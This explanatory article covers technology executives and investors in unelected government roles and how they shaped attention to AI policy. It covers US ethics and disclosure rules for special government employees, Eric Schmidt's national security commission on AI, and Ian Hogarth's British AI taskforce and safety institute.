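# Technology Leaders in Unelected Government Roles and Policy Attention to AI

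## Unelected government roles for technology executives, and how policy attention works

Governments have long appointed unelected people to public roles, many of them from business. Since 2018, some have come from the technology industry to work partly or entirely on artificial intelligence (AI). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired a US commission on AI and national security that reported in 2021. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, in early 2025. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised the same administration on AI. In Britain, technology investors have helped ministers with AI policy.

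People disagree about how technology executives who take unelected government roles affect the policy agenda, the short list of issues that officials are seriously working on at a given time. Some of the disagreement is about law, because the legal form of a post determines how much its holder may decide and how much the public may learn about the holder's finances. The rest is about how issues gain and lose officials' attention, which depends on many things besides who holds which office.

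### Four kinds of role

The US executive branch brings in outsiders in four ways. A full-time appointee leaves private employment to run or help run part of the government. A special government employee does temporary work that the government expects to take no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, and may keep a private job. An advisory committee member belongs to a group of outsiders, such as the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), that makes recommendations but not decisions. An informal adviser holds no government post but has access to someone who does.

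| Role | Who appoints | What the person may decide | What the person must disclose | Private job and holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time appointee | The president, with Senate consent for the most senior posts, or an agency head | Whatever the office has power over | Finances, in a public report for senior posts | No outside pay for the government work; may keep holdings but must stay out of matters that affect them, unless a waiver or exemption applies |
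| Special government employee | The president, the White House or an agency | Whatever the post has power over | Finances, publicly only in senior-graded posts that last beyond 60 days; otherwise in confidence | May keep job, salary and holdings; same rule on conflicts |
| Advisory committee member | The president, an agency head, or whoever the founding statute names | Nothing alone; the committee recommends | Finances, usually in confidence; the committee itself works largely in the open | May keep all of them; a special waiver exists |
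| Informal adviser | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing | May keep all of them |

A person's title does not reliably show which row they belong in. For example, "AI czar" is the informal name for whoever coordinates AI policy in the White House, who could be either a full-time official or a special government employee.

Conflict-of-interest rules apply to government officers and employees, so a chief executive who advises the president informally, even every day, does not have to file a disclosure form or sell any shares. However, a 1977 Justice Department opinion on an informal presidential adviser concluded that giving advice left him outside the rules, but that taking charge of the government's work on a subject made him a special government employee.

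### The 130-day rule

Congress created the special government employee category in 1962 to make it easier to recruit part-time experts. Earlier conflict-of-interest law treated experts who worked for the government a few days a year much like full-time officials, and candidates for part-time boards and commissions kept turning down offers. *Counting Days of Service for Special Government Employees* (Cusick, 2007), a memorandum to agencies from the director of the Office of Government Ethics, traces this history and explains how to count the days.

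Section 202 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code defines a special government employee as an officer or employee whom the government retains, designates, appoints or employs, paid or unpaid, to perform temporary duties for no more than 130 days in any 365 consecutive days. The work may be full-time or intermittent. The definition does not limit the person's rank or authority.

In practice, the 130-day limit applies to the agency's good-faith estimate, made before the person starts, of how many days they will serve over the next 365 days. If the estimate is 130 or fewer, the special status holds for the whole year, even if the person works longer. An overrun matters only at the next appointment, when the agency must estimate again and the previous year's total affects whether an estimate of 130 or fewer is still believable.

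Any day with paid work counts as a full day, including weekends and holidays. Unpaid days count too, except, according to Cusick, those spent only on filling in personnel forms, scheduling meetings, sending a brief e-mail (even on a matter of substance), or reading briefly at home. An adviser who sends many messages in one day cannot dismiss each as trivial. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel once refused a Defense Department request to count eight hours of work, spread over several days, as one day toward a related 60-day limit. Someone who works five days a week reaches 130 days in 26 weeks, and someone who works all seven reaches it in under 19. Musk held his 2025 post on these terms.

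The 60-day limit uses days already served instead of an estimate. Employees below it face looser versions of some restrictions on representing private clients before the government, and may not have to report their finances publicly. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure* lists special government employees among the public filers only if they rank above GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary civil-service pay scale. The rest file a confidential form, which the agency keeps and the public cannot see, according to Straus's *Office of Government Ethics*.

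Some members of Congress think the special government employee category is now used beyond its original purpose. The sponsors of one House bill acknowledge in its findings that the vast majority of these employees sit on advisory committees and have a limited role. They object to a select few who have taken on authority equal to that of senior full-time officials without notice to Congress or the public, and to people who have kept the status past 130 days. Representative Dave Min's *Special Government Employees Transparency Act of 2025*, introduced in March 2025, would enforce the 130-day limit and create a public database of certain appointees.

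### Conflicts of interest, waivers and open meetings

Special government employees are subject to the main conflict-of-interest law, Section 208 of the same title of the U.S. Code. It forbids executive-branch officials to take a personal and substantial part in a matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice or a recommendation counts as taking part. The interests of a spouse, minor child, general partner or prospective employer count as the official's own, as do those of any organisation the official still serves as an officer, director, trustee or employee. This last provision matters most for business people, because a chief executive who enters government without leaving the company brings all of the company's interests under the rule. The law does not cover the president or vice president.

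The rule covers only "particular matters", such as contracts, applications, claims and investigations. The implementing regulation, *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (Office of Government Ethics, 2016), requires officials to withdraw from a matter that would have a direct and predictable effect on their finances, unless they first obtain a waiver or an exemption applies. A policy narrowly focused on one identifiable industry can be a particular matter, but a broad policy that affects a large and diverse group is not. Rules on the export of AI chips look like particular matters, while a national AI strategy looks more like a broad policy. Much of an AI adviser's work probably falls somewhere between.

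An official with a conflict can sell the asset, stay out of the matter or seek a waiver. Any executive-branch official may ask for the general waiver, which requires the official to disclose the interest in full and the person responsible for the appointment to determine in writing that it is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's service. Special government employees on advisory committees can receive a separate waiver, which requires a written finding that the need for their services outweighs the potential for a conflict. The committee test is looser because it can allow a large interest when the need for the person's services is great enough.

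The president has delegated the power to grant waivers for presidential commissions and much of the White House staff to his own counsel. David Sacks advised on AI under waivers. Agencies must provide a copy of a waiver on request, except for anything that freedom-of-information law allows them to withhold, but section 208 does not require them to announce it.

A separate provision, Section 209, bars officials from taking pay for their government work from anyone but the government. It does not apply to special government employees or to any official who serves without government pay, so a wealthy appointee who declines a salary is exempt even in a full-time job.

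Advisory committees must follow openness rules that do not apply to individual advisers. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers advisory groups that are set up by a statute, the president or an agency and include people from outside the government. Each committee needs a charter and members who represent a fair balance of views. It must announce its meetings in the Federal Register (the government's daily journal), let the public attend and submit statements, and make its minutes and papers available. An agency may close all or part of a meeting, for instance to protect classified information, if it gives its reasons in writing. Subcommittees that report only to the full committee can generally meet in private, and they do a good deal of drafting. A president can also avoid these rules by consulting the same people one at a time.

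### How an issue reaches the agenda

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is still the usual starting point for studying policy attention. Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington about health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He wanted to know why some subjects got serious attention while others that were no less pressing got none.

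Kingdon argued that three processes run side by side, largely independent of one another. In one, officials come to see a condition as a problem, because a statistic worsens or a disaster occurs. In another, specialists circulate proposals for years, discarding those that look unworkable or unaffordable and getting used to the rest. The third is politics, meaning elections, changes of personnel and the national mood. An issue rises on the policy agenda when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political moment coincide, which Kingdon called a policy window. These windows close quickly, and someone usually has to connect the three while one is open. He called these people policy entrepreneurs, and thought they needed persistence, political connections and some claim to a hearing, the last of which a well-known technology executive already has on entering government.

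Kingdon also found that presidents and their senior appointees had the most influence over which subjects reached the agenda, while less visible people (career staff, academics, consultants) did more to shape the proposals. On that account, a full-time appointee with the president's confidence should be able to put AI on the agenda, and an advisory committee should have more effect on which proposals officials consider once it is there.

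An executive's influence on policy attention is hard to measure because technology executives tend to arrive with a new government, and a change of government opens policy windows by itself. If attention to AI then rises, the executive's arrival and the election are both possible causes. Events in the industry are another. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and interest in AI policy surged in 2023 without such an appointment.

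Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), base their account of policy change on the limited attention of government leaders, who can deal with only a few issues at a time. A government can handle thousands of issues at once only because it divides them among specialised committees, agencies and interest groups. Most policies therefore stay with their specialists and change little for years. Occasionally an issue moves beyond its specialists, new participants get involved, and policy changes a great deal in a short period. American nuclear power was one of their cases. For years a small circle of officials, legislators and companies ran it, and it was associated with progress. Then critics linked it to danger and took their case to regulators, courts and the states, and within roughly a decade the politics had turned against the industry.

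In their account, sudden jumps in attention are normal, so a jump soon after an appointment is weaker evidence of the appointee's influence than it seems. They also distinguish a leader's attention from a government's, since a president may stop talking about AI while a standards agency continues to test models.

### What counts as attention

Policy attention is the time and space that governments give an issue. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they count traces of it, and each count has its own gaps.

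Congressional hearings are the classic measure of policy attention. Baumgartner and Jones built a database that sorts them by topic back to the 1940s. But committee chairs choose the subjects, and a count of hearings omits closed briefings and gives a one-hour session the same weight as a week of testimony. Bills are more numerous but mean less, since a member can introduce one with almost no effort and most never become law. A count of bills may also miss an important AI clause inside a defence bill. An executive order shows that an issue reached the president, but a count of orders misses any that the president dropped before signing. Speeches show what leaders want the public to hear, which may have little to do with how they spend their time. Staff numbers and budgets come closest to measuring sustained work, but they lag by a year or more, and agencies seldom report how many people work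 on each subject.

Other counts measure the attention of people outside government. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry organisations had hired 85% of them. This is good evidence that companies expected government action, but it is a poor measure of officials' attention.

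Even a simple count of public comments depends on which ones are included. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They kept 2,664 after removing very short submissions, duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text. Individuals had sent about four-fifths of the very short submissions. The larger total is a rough measure of public interest, and the smaller one is a rough measure of how much argument reached the agencies.

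Attention can also occur without influence. Tran and colleagues describe Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text.

Nearly all these measures also lump different subjects together. A hearing on chip exports, one on AI and jobs, and one on models that escape human control would each count as one AI hearing, so the total could rise while attention to any one of these subjects fell.

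### Three claims about executives in government

Supporters of these appointments argue that executives bring knowledge the government lacks, and that AI gets more attention as a result. Robert F. Kennedy, then attorney general, made the argument about knowledge in 1963, when he wrote that a main purpose of the new law creating the special category was to help the government obtain "persons with special knowledge and skills whose principal employment is outside the Government". The case looks stronger for AI than for most subjects, because a few companies build the most capable systems and officials see little of how they do it. Wei and colleagues, who worry about industry influence, still call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical expertise. If the supporters are right, attention to AI should rise after an executive arrives by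 more than events outside government would explain, and some of the increase should last after the executive leaves.

Critics say that technology executives in government steer the agenda toward their industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, and that the dominant technology companies that supply it have a stake in the outcome. The result is usually called capture, meaning that policy comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

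Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture more strictly, as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry influence produced through some identifiable mechanism. Bad policy that industry did not influence is not capture, and neither is successful lobbying for a good policy. In the classic model, from the economist George Stigler in 1971, established firms seek strict rules to keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues' definition also covers firms that seek weak rules or none.

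The paper lists 15 mechanisms of industry influence in five groups. Companies can engage with officials directly, for example through lobbying. They can shape officials' incentives through donations or the "revolving door". The paper's definition of the revolving door includes industry employees who leave to work for the government, so an executive's appointment is an instance of it. Companies can also shape the information officials receive by setting the agenda, withholding facts or flooding officials with material. The fourth group is cultural, since officials tend to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people in their social circle, or people of higher status. The fifth works indirectly, through academics, the media, auditors and public opinion.

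To find out which of these operate in US policy on general-purpose AI, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts from government, research and civil society in January and February 2024. Interviewees described agenda-setting as important in 15 interviews, lobbying and other advocacy in 13, the capture of academics in 10 and the management of information in 9. They described companies that warned of losing an AI race with China, presented safety and innovation as opposites, or drew officials into technical detail where the companies had the advantage. Status came up in seven interviews, and one expert thought officials wanted to be near "the cool tech CEO". Some experts saw the revolving door as pervasive in Congress, while others thought it was not yet a major issue. Their examples, like the account in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and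 oversight*, mostly concerned officials who had left for industry, not executives who had entered government.

Most of the experts interviewed feared that rules would be too weak, and only three interviews touched on firms using regulation against competitors. Most interviewees did not think US policy was captured at the time. These opinions date from early 2024, before the second Trump administration, and the sample included nobody then employed by a company that develops general-purpose models. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation, which makes it hard to agree on when an outcome goes against the public interest.

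Tran and colleagues partially tested the information mechanisms. Controlling for comment length, they found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. They found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. However, this channel is open to the public, and an executive with a White House post does not need it.

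Others doubt the charge for more general reasons. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that in recent decades technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, though large ones have often used existing rules to their advantage. It adds that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, media companies, schools and the healthcare industry.

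The last claim is that everyday politics takes attention away from long-term AI risk, meaning severe harm from more capable future AI, including loss of human control. Its proponents assume, much as Baumgartner and Jones do, that leaders can deal with only a few issues at a time, so a budget fight, a trade dispute or an election will crowd out a danger that has no set date. An executive who worried about AI before taking office may spend the months there on other things, and may leave with more enemies and fewer people willing to listen. Researchers who study present harms such as discrimination and surveillance often make the opposite complaint, that talk of future catastrophe distracts from those harms.

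The claim can be true of some people but not others. A leader may lose interest in long-term risk while the responsible agency keeps its staff and budget, or an agency may lose both while public worry grows. Experiments on crowding out have mostly tested members of the public, whose attention may work differently from a busy president's.

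## Eric Schmidt and the National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2021

Congress wanted advice on AI before Eric Schmidt began giving it. Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in March 2018 to set up a commission on AI and national security. That August Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in its annual defence authorisation act, which sets policy for the Pentagon. The secretary of defence chose two of the 15 members, the secretary of commerce chose one, and the chair and ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of six congressional committees chose the other 12. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first of two rulings in a lawsuit over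 the commission's secrecy.

Schmidt was chair by January 2019, when AIwire's *U.S. Moves to Get AI House in Order* (2019) reported the commission's members. He had run Google from 2001 to 2011 and had led the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, since 2016. He stayed on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, until June 2019. His vice chair, Robert Work, was a former deputy secretary of defence.

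Four other members worked for companies that sell cloud computing: Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon Web Services; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Andrew Moore, head of AI at Google Cloud. The rest came mostly from universities, research institutes, investment firms and earlier government jobs.

The members were temporary federal employees, and all of them had other jobs. The full commission met about every other month and its working groups monthly, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's second ruling in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Congress gave the commission $10 million from the defence budget but set an unrealistic timetable. The first report was due in February 2019, within 180 days of the act, but the commission did not hold its first full meeting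 until 11 March and delivered the report in July. Congress later extended the commission's life by a year, to October 2021.

Before finishing their final report, the commissioners sent Congress and the White House two interim reports, several quarterly memoranda and draft legislative text. They explained in NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report that AI was moving too fast for them to give their advice only once. Much of their influence on legislation therefore came before the final report.

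### What the final report recommended

On 1 March 2021, the commissioners unanimously approved NSCAI's *Final Report*, which VentureBeat put at 756 pages. In the executive summary, they warned that China could overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade and that the government was neither organising nor investing to prevent it. They wanted the Pentagon to be ready to use AI throughout its work by 2025. They also called for a technology council in the White House under the vice president, a new academy to train digital specialists for government, and easier immigration for skilled AI workers.

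The commissioners also proposed large increases in federal spending on AI and microelectronics. Federal spending on AI research outside defence was just under $1 billion in fiscal year 2020, according to *Accelerating AI Innovation*, the research chapter of NSCAI's report. The commissioners proposed doubling it every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026, which implies $2 billion in 2022. The increase would have brought it near the federal budget for biomedical research. They also asked for $8 billion a year for defence AI research by 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). A draft of the detailed plans added about $30 billion over five years for microelectronics, according to Defense Daily.

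The commission's schedule called for non-defence federal spending on AI research to reach $16 billion in fiscal 2025. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the actual figure at roughly $3.3 billion. That is still more than three times the 2020 level, if the two counts are comparable, but ChatGPT's release in between gave Congress other reasons to spend.

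### Which recommendations became law

Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, told the AI newsletter The Batch that lawmakers had put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021 (*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*). That count comes from the commission's own side, and it does not show what Congress would have done without the advice. The act became law on 1 January 2021, so these recommendations date from the 2020 memoranda, and others had also proposed several of them.

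In one of the 19, Congress told the Pentagon to test military recruits' aptitude for computational thinking, roughly the ability to break a problem into steps that a computer could follow. The commission probably originated this provision, since one so narrow and technical rarely reaches a defence bill unless somebody drafts it and pushes for it.

The case of the National AI Research Resource is more mixed. It was meant to give university researchers access to computing power and data that only large companies could afford. By its third-quarter memorandum in 2020, the commission had proposed a pilot and asked for research funds to be doubled. Leaders of Stanford University's AI institute were campaigning for much the same resource, which they called a national research cloud, and members of both parties introduced a bill that June to plan it. The 2021 defence act created a task force, which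 reported in January 2023, and the National Science Foundation opened a pilot a year later. The commission seems to have sped this up by adding a national security argument to the existing argument about academic research.

The commissioners endorsed an effort already under way in Congress to subsidise chip manufacturing. A bipartisan group introduced the CHIPS for America Act in June 2020, and Congress authorised its subsidies in the same defence act. The final report recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and fund factories at home. Congress appropriated about $52.7 billion for the programme in August 2022. By then a worldwide chip shortage had idled car plants, and this probably won the programme more votes than any commission could have.

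Export controls are the hardest policy to credit to the commission. The commissioners recommended that the United States and its allies jointly restrict China's access to advanced chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted China's access to that equipment and to the most powerful AI chips, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023. But American officials had begun pressing the Dutch government to block sales of the most advanced machines before the commission's first report. One commissioner, Jason Matheny, joined the White House staff in 2021 to work on technology and national security, and could argue for the controls from there. The commission probably brought an existing policy to a wider audience, with its alumni having at least as much influence as its reports.

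One of the commission's more original proposals was an independent National Technology Foundation to turn research into products. In 2022 Congress instead wrote into law a technology directorate inside the National Science Foundation, an approach closer to a bill that Senators Chuck Schumer and Todd Young had introduced in May 2020.

Kingdon expected advisers of this kind to influence the choice of proposals more than the agenda, and that fits most of the commission's record. AI was already gaining attention in Washington when the commission started work. President Trump had signed an executive order on American leadership in AI a month before its first full meeting.

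### China and long-term risk in the final report

NSCAI's *The Final Report* has 16 chapters in two halves, "Defending America in the AI Era" and "Winning the Technology Competition". Chapters in the second half include "The Talent Competition", "Technology Protection" and "A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation". Inside Defense, a trade publication, judged that the commission framed most of its findings in terms of competition with China. The executive summary supports this judgment. It mentions China seven times and Russia twice, but does not mention loss of control, artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) or superintelligence. The chapter titles and short chapter summaries in the online edition don't mention them either.

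According to its contents page, NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) devotes nine pages to its chapter on autonomous weapons and the risks of AI in warfare, more than to any other of its first six chapters. The commissioners' main worry in that chapter was that AI weapons could start or escalate a war between states. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, but wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

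Another chapter covers reliability, testing and human oversight, which also matter to people who worry about losing control of AI. But the commissioners gave a different reason for them in the executive summary, arguing that if AI systems fail unpredictably, leaders will not adopt them, Congress will not fund them and the public will not support them.

Schmidt may have had little to do with this emphasis. Congress had told the commission to find ways to advance AI for national security. The list of subjects Congress gave it began with competitiveness and technological advantage, and included ethics and the risks of military use, but not loss of control. Lack of knowledge among the members does not explain the omission either, since Horvitz had co-chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009, and Matheny had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction.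 The report is weak evidence that rivalry with China drew attention away from long-term risk, which was already getting almost no attention in Washington in 2018. It is better evidence that people who know about a subject will not necessarily raise it when their instructions emphasize other subjects.

### EPIC's lawsuit over open meetings

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit in Washington, objected to the commission's secrecy almost from the start. The commission held five full meetings between March 2019 and January 2020 and received more than 100 briefings in its first year. EPIC found that it had not announced any of the meetings in the Federal Register or opened any to the public. EPIC asked the Pentagon for records in February 2019 and the commission in September. When neither produced any, EPIC sued the commission, the Pentagon and Schmidt on 27 September.

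Government lawyers argued that the commission was not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request existing records. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected this argument on 3 December 2019 because Congress had placed the commission "in the executive branch" as an independent establishment, and FOIA covers any establishment in that branch. He also noted that Congress had expressly exempted a separate commission on cyber security from FOIA in the same defence act, so it evidently knew how to write an exemption but had not written one for the AI commission.

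The government then argued that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee with a duty to hold open meetings. Its lawyers added that the members were permanent part-time employees, which would have exempted the commission from the advisory committee law. On 1 June 2020 McFadden rejected both arguments. He held that nothing in the two laws prevented Congress from applying both to one body, and that people with day jobs who worked occasionally for a temporary commission were neither permanent nor part-time in the law's sense. He found that the commission had to announce its meetings, open them and make its records available.

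EPIC had already begun to receive documents under the first ruling. The documents eventually included the commissioners' e-mails, material from closed working groups, and an internal report on Chinese surveillance that called the surveillance's consequences "draconian" but described mass surveillance as a "killer application" for AI. In July 2021 the parties settled the remaining dispute, over EPIC's legal fees, and the court dismissed the case on 7 July, as Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported.

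In the preface, the commissioners named transparency as one of their two guiding principles. They listed five public meetings with about 15 hours of deliberation, more than 2,500 pages of released material and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment, but did not mention that a court had told them to open the meetings.

Openness seems to have informed the public more than it changed the commissioners' recommendations. They proposed safeguards for the government's own use of AI, including risk assessments, independent auditing and a task force to consider legal limits. But they declined to ask Congress for the binding restrictions on AI that EPIC had urged.

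### Schmidt's investments

The commission's members were advising the government to spend heavily on an industry in which many of them worked or invested, and Schmidt attracted most of the criticism. In October 2022 CNBC reported, based on investment data, that he had made a handful of direct investments in AI start-ups while chair, beginning with a freight-logistics business. Newsio (2022), which reposted the article, quotes Walter Shaub, a former director of the Office of Government Ethics: "It's absolutely a conflict of interest." CNBC found no indication that Schmidt had broken any ethics rule or law.

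Both can be right, because a national AI strategy is probably too broad to count as a particular matter under the main conflict-of-interest law. Schmidt filed a 38-page disclosure, far longer than his colleagues', but the government withheld all of it when EPIC asked for the commission's records, as EPIC later complained. As a result, only officials could check his advice against his holdings.

The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group generally critical of large technology companies, raised a different objection in *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*. It reported that in 2019, while Schmidt was warning that China used AI to advance an "autocratic agenda", his private foundation put $17 million into an investment that the group counts among his ties to China's AI industry. This is awkward for Schmidt, but it does not show that the money influenced his advice, which was consistently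 hostile to Chinese AI and, if anything, ran against the investment.

Schmidt was a defendant in the EPIC case, where the government's lawyers replied for him and argued only about which laws applied. On the substance, Schmidt and Work argued in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that the country had to make big decisions immediately, even though much about AI remained unknown. Another defence is that Congress had asked for outside experts on the commission, and most people who understood the most advanced AI systems had a financial interest in them.

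It is harder to say whether the result counts as capture. The commissioners wanted the government to create markets for AI by buying more of it, and to build research infrastructure that included cloud computing, which four members' employers sold. But they also complained in the research chapter that AI was concentrated in too few organisations and that commercial agendas were dictating its future, and they wanted public money to support researchers outside the leading companies. A commission working purely for Google and Amazon would be unlikely to have written that. The mechanism in Wei and colleagues' definition was present, but it is not clear that the outcome went against the public interest. Congress also never approved most of the money.

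### After the commission

The commission kept lobbying after its final report. Its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, said the members would spend the next six months trying to get specific proposals into the next defence act, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. The commission closed in October 2021.

Schmidt, Work and Bajraktari continued their work privately. In 2021 Schmidt co-founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that operates under his family's private foundation and does much of what the commission did. He was still its chair and main funder in June 2025, when Fortune (2025) covered its AI exhibition in Washington. The governor of Mississippi gave a keynote speech there and was courting companies to build data centres in his state. As a private body, the project does not have to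 open its meetings, release its records or have its chair file a disclosure, so the rulings that EPIC won do not apply to it.

Washington's attention to AI did not obviously fall when Schmidt left office. The chip subsidies and the export controls both came the following year, and ChatGPT was released a month after the controls. Schmidt's own attention shifted toward the dangers of AI. In May 2023 he told a conference of chief executives that AI posed an existential risk, which he defined as many people "harmed or killed". In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. The paper discusses loss of control at length, a danger that the commission's executive summary had left out, though it still treats it as a problem between the United States and China. It proposes that rival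 states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

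## Technology investors in the British government's AI work, 2023 to 2026

Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, wrote about losing control of AI before he joined the British government, whereas Eric Schmidt began to write about it after he left office. Hogarth had co-founded Songkick, a concert-listings company, and the venture capital fund Plural, and he co-wrote an annual report on the state of AI. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay published in the Financial Times on 13 April 2023, Hogarth (2023) wrote that he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups and was worried by what he had seen. By "God-like AI" he meant a superintelligent computer that learns without supervision and can transform the world around it.

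He thought such a system could end in the "obsolescence or destruction of the human race", a line quoted in Longreads' 2023 summary of the essay. He wanted AI companies to cooperate, accept some government oversight and spend more on alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend). According to a newspaper column reposted by Today in the Markets, he also urged legislators to question the heads of the leading laboratories under oath and proposed an international research agency modelled on Cern, the European particle physics laboratory. Two months later he was chairing the British government's new AI taskforce.

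### How the taskforce turned to safety

The government had promised a taskforce before the essay appeared, in a March 2023 review of foreign and defence policy. The main aim was to give Britain its own capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind services such as ChatGPT. On 24 April, 11 days after the essay, ministers gave the taskforce £100 million. Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes a plan to develop "safe and reliable" models to rival ChatGPT and to use them in areas such as health care and education.

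By 18 June the taskforce's aim had changed. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced that Hogarth would report directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, and that a key focus would be safety research ahead of a global summit that autumn. The budget was still £100 million. Hogarth publicly invited specialists to apply, writing "We have £100m to spend on AI safety", according to *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

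Hogarth probably did not cause this change, because most of it came before his appointment. Interest in AI policy had been growing since ChatGPT's release. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Hundreds of technology leaders signed it, including Elon Musk (Skidelsky, *FrankenTech*, 2023). Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. Six days later those three and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023) gave this statement as the background to the appointment. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June.

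The essay may explain why Sunak chose Hogarth. It was the most-read story on the newspaper's website that week, according to a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. But the government did not adopt the essay's boldest proposals, the questioning under oath and the international agency.

Hogarth's clearest contribution was to staffing. In the taskforce's first progress report, that September, he wrote that the department had employed one full-time researcher with experience of frontier AI when he arrived. He recruited others from AI companies and universities, and put Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, on an advisory board. Ministers had modelled the taskforce on the one that bought Britain's Covid vaccines, so its chair could hire and spend faster than a normal department. An official with the same budget but without Hogarth's contacts would probably have found it harder to persuade people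 to leave AI companies for government pay.

### The Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute

Matt Clifford helped prepare the summit. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in people before they have started a company, and he chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science. In the summer of 2023 Sunak made him and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, the two representatives who negotiated with other governments and the AI companies. Clifford also became vice-chair of Hogarth's advisory board.

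The summit took place at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They named cyber security and biotechnology as areas of particular concern, and attributed some of the risk to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration put into diplomatic language what Hogarth had written about in April, and went well beyond anything in the executive summary of the Schmidt commission's report two years earlier.

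The commitments were much weaker than the description of the danger. Governments promised to identify shared risks, develop their own policies and meet again, but nobody promised to slow AI development. On the second day, the leading companies agreed to let governments test their new models before release, though no law required the companies to do so.

More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals objected in an open letter that the summit was a closed event and marginalised the workers and communities AI was already affecting. The declaration mentioned bias, privacy and fairness, but more briefly than catastrophic risks. The summit's agenda partly supports the objection, but it's less clear that officials would have spent the two days on workers' rights if they had not been discussing catastrophic risks.

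At the summit Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body inside the technology department, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. The institute tests models for dangerous abilities and publishes research, but has no power to stop a release. The summit also produced an international scientific report on AI safety. Bengio has led it, and more than 100 experts have worked on it with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 governments, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026).

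### Hogarth's investments

Hogarth owned shares in companies that his taskforce was going to test. The UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) names four holdings that fell directly within its scope: Anthropic and Stability AI, which build large models; Conjecture, which works on AI safety; and Lakera, which sells security tools for AI. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and in Faculty, an AI company that officials had judged out of scope. He kept the Stability AI shares under an arrangement that gives him no personal gain.

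Officials fixed the sale price of Hogarth's shares at their value in June 2023, when he took the job, so he could not profit from any later rise. This was a demanding condition, because investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in the spring of 2023 and more than $60 billion in March 2025. Hogarth also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share what he learned in office with his outside contacts.

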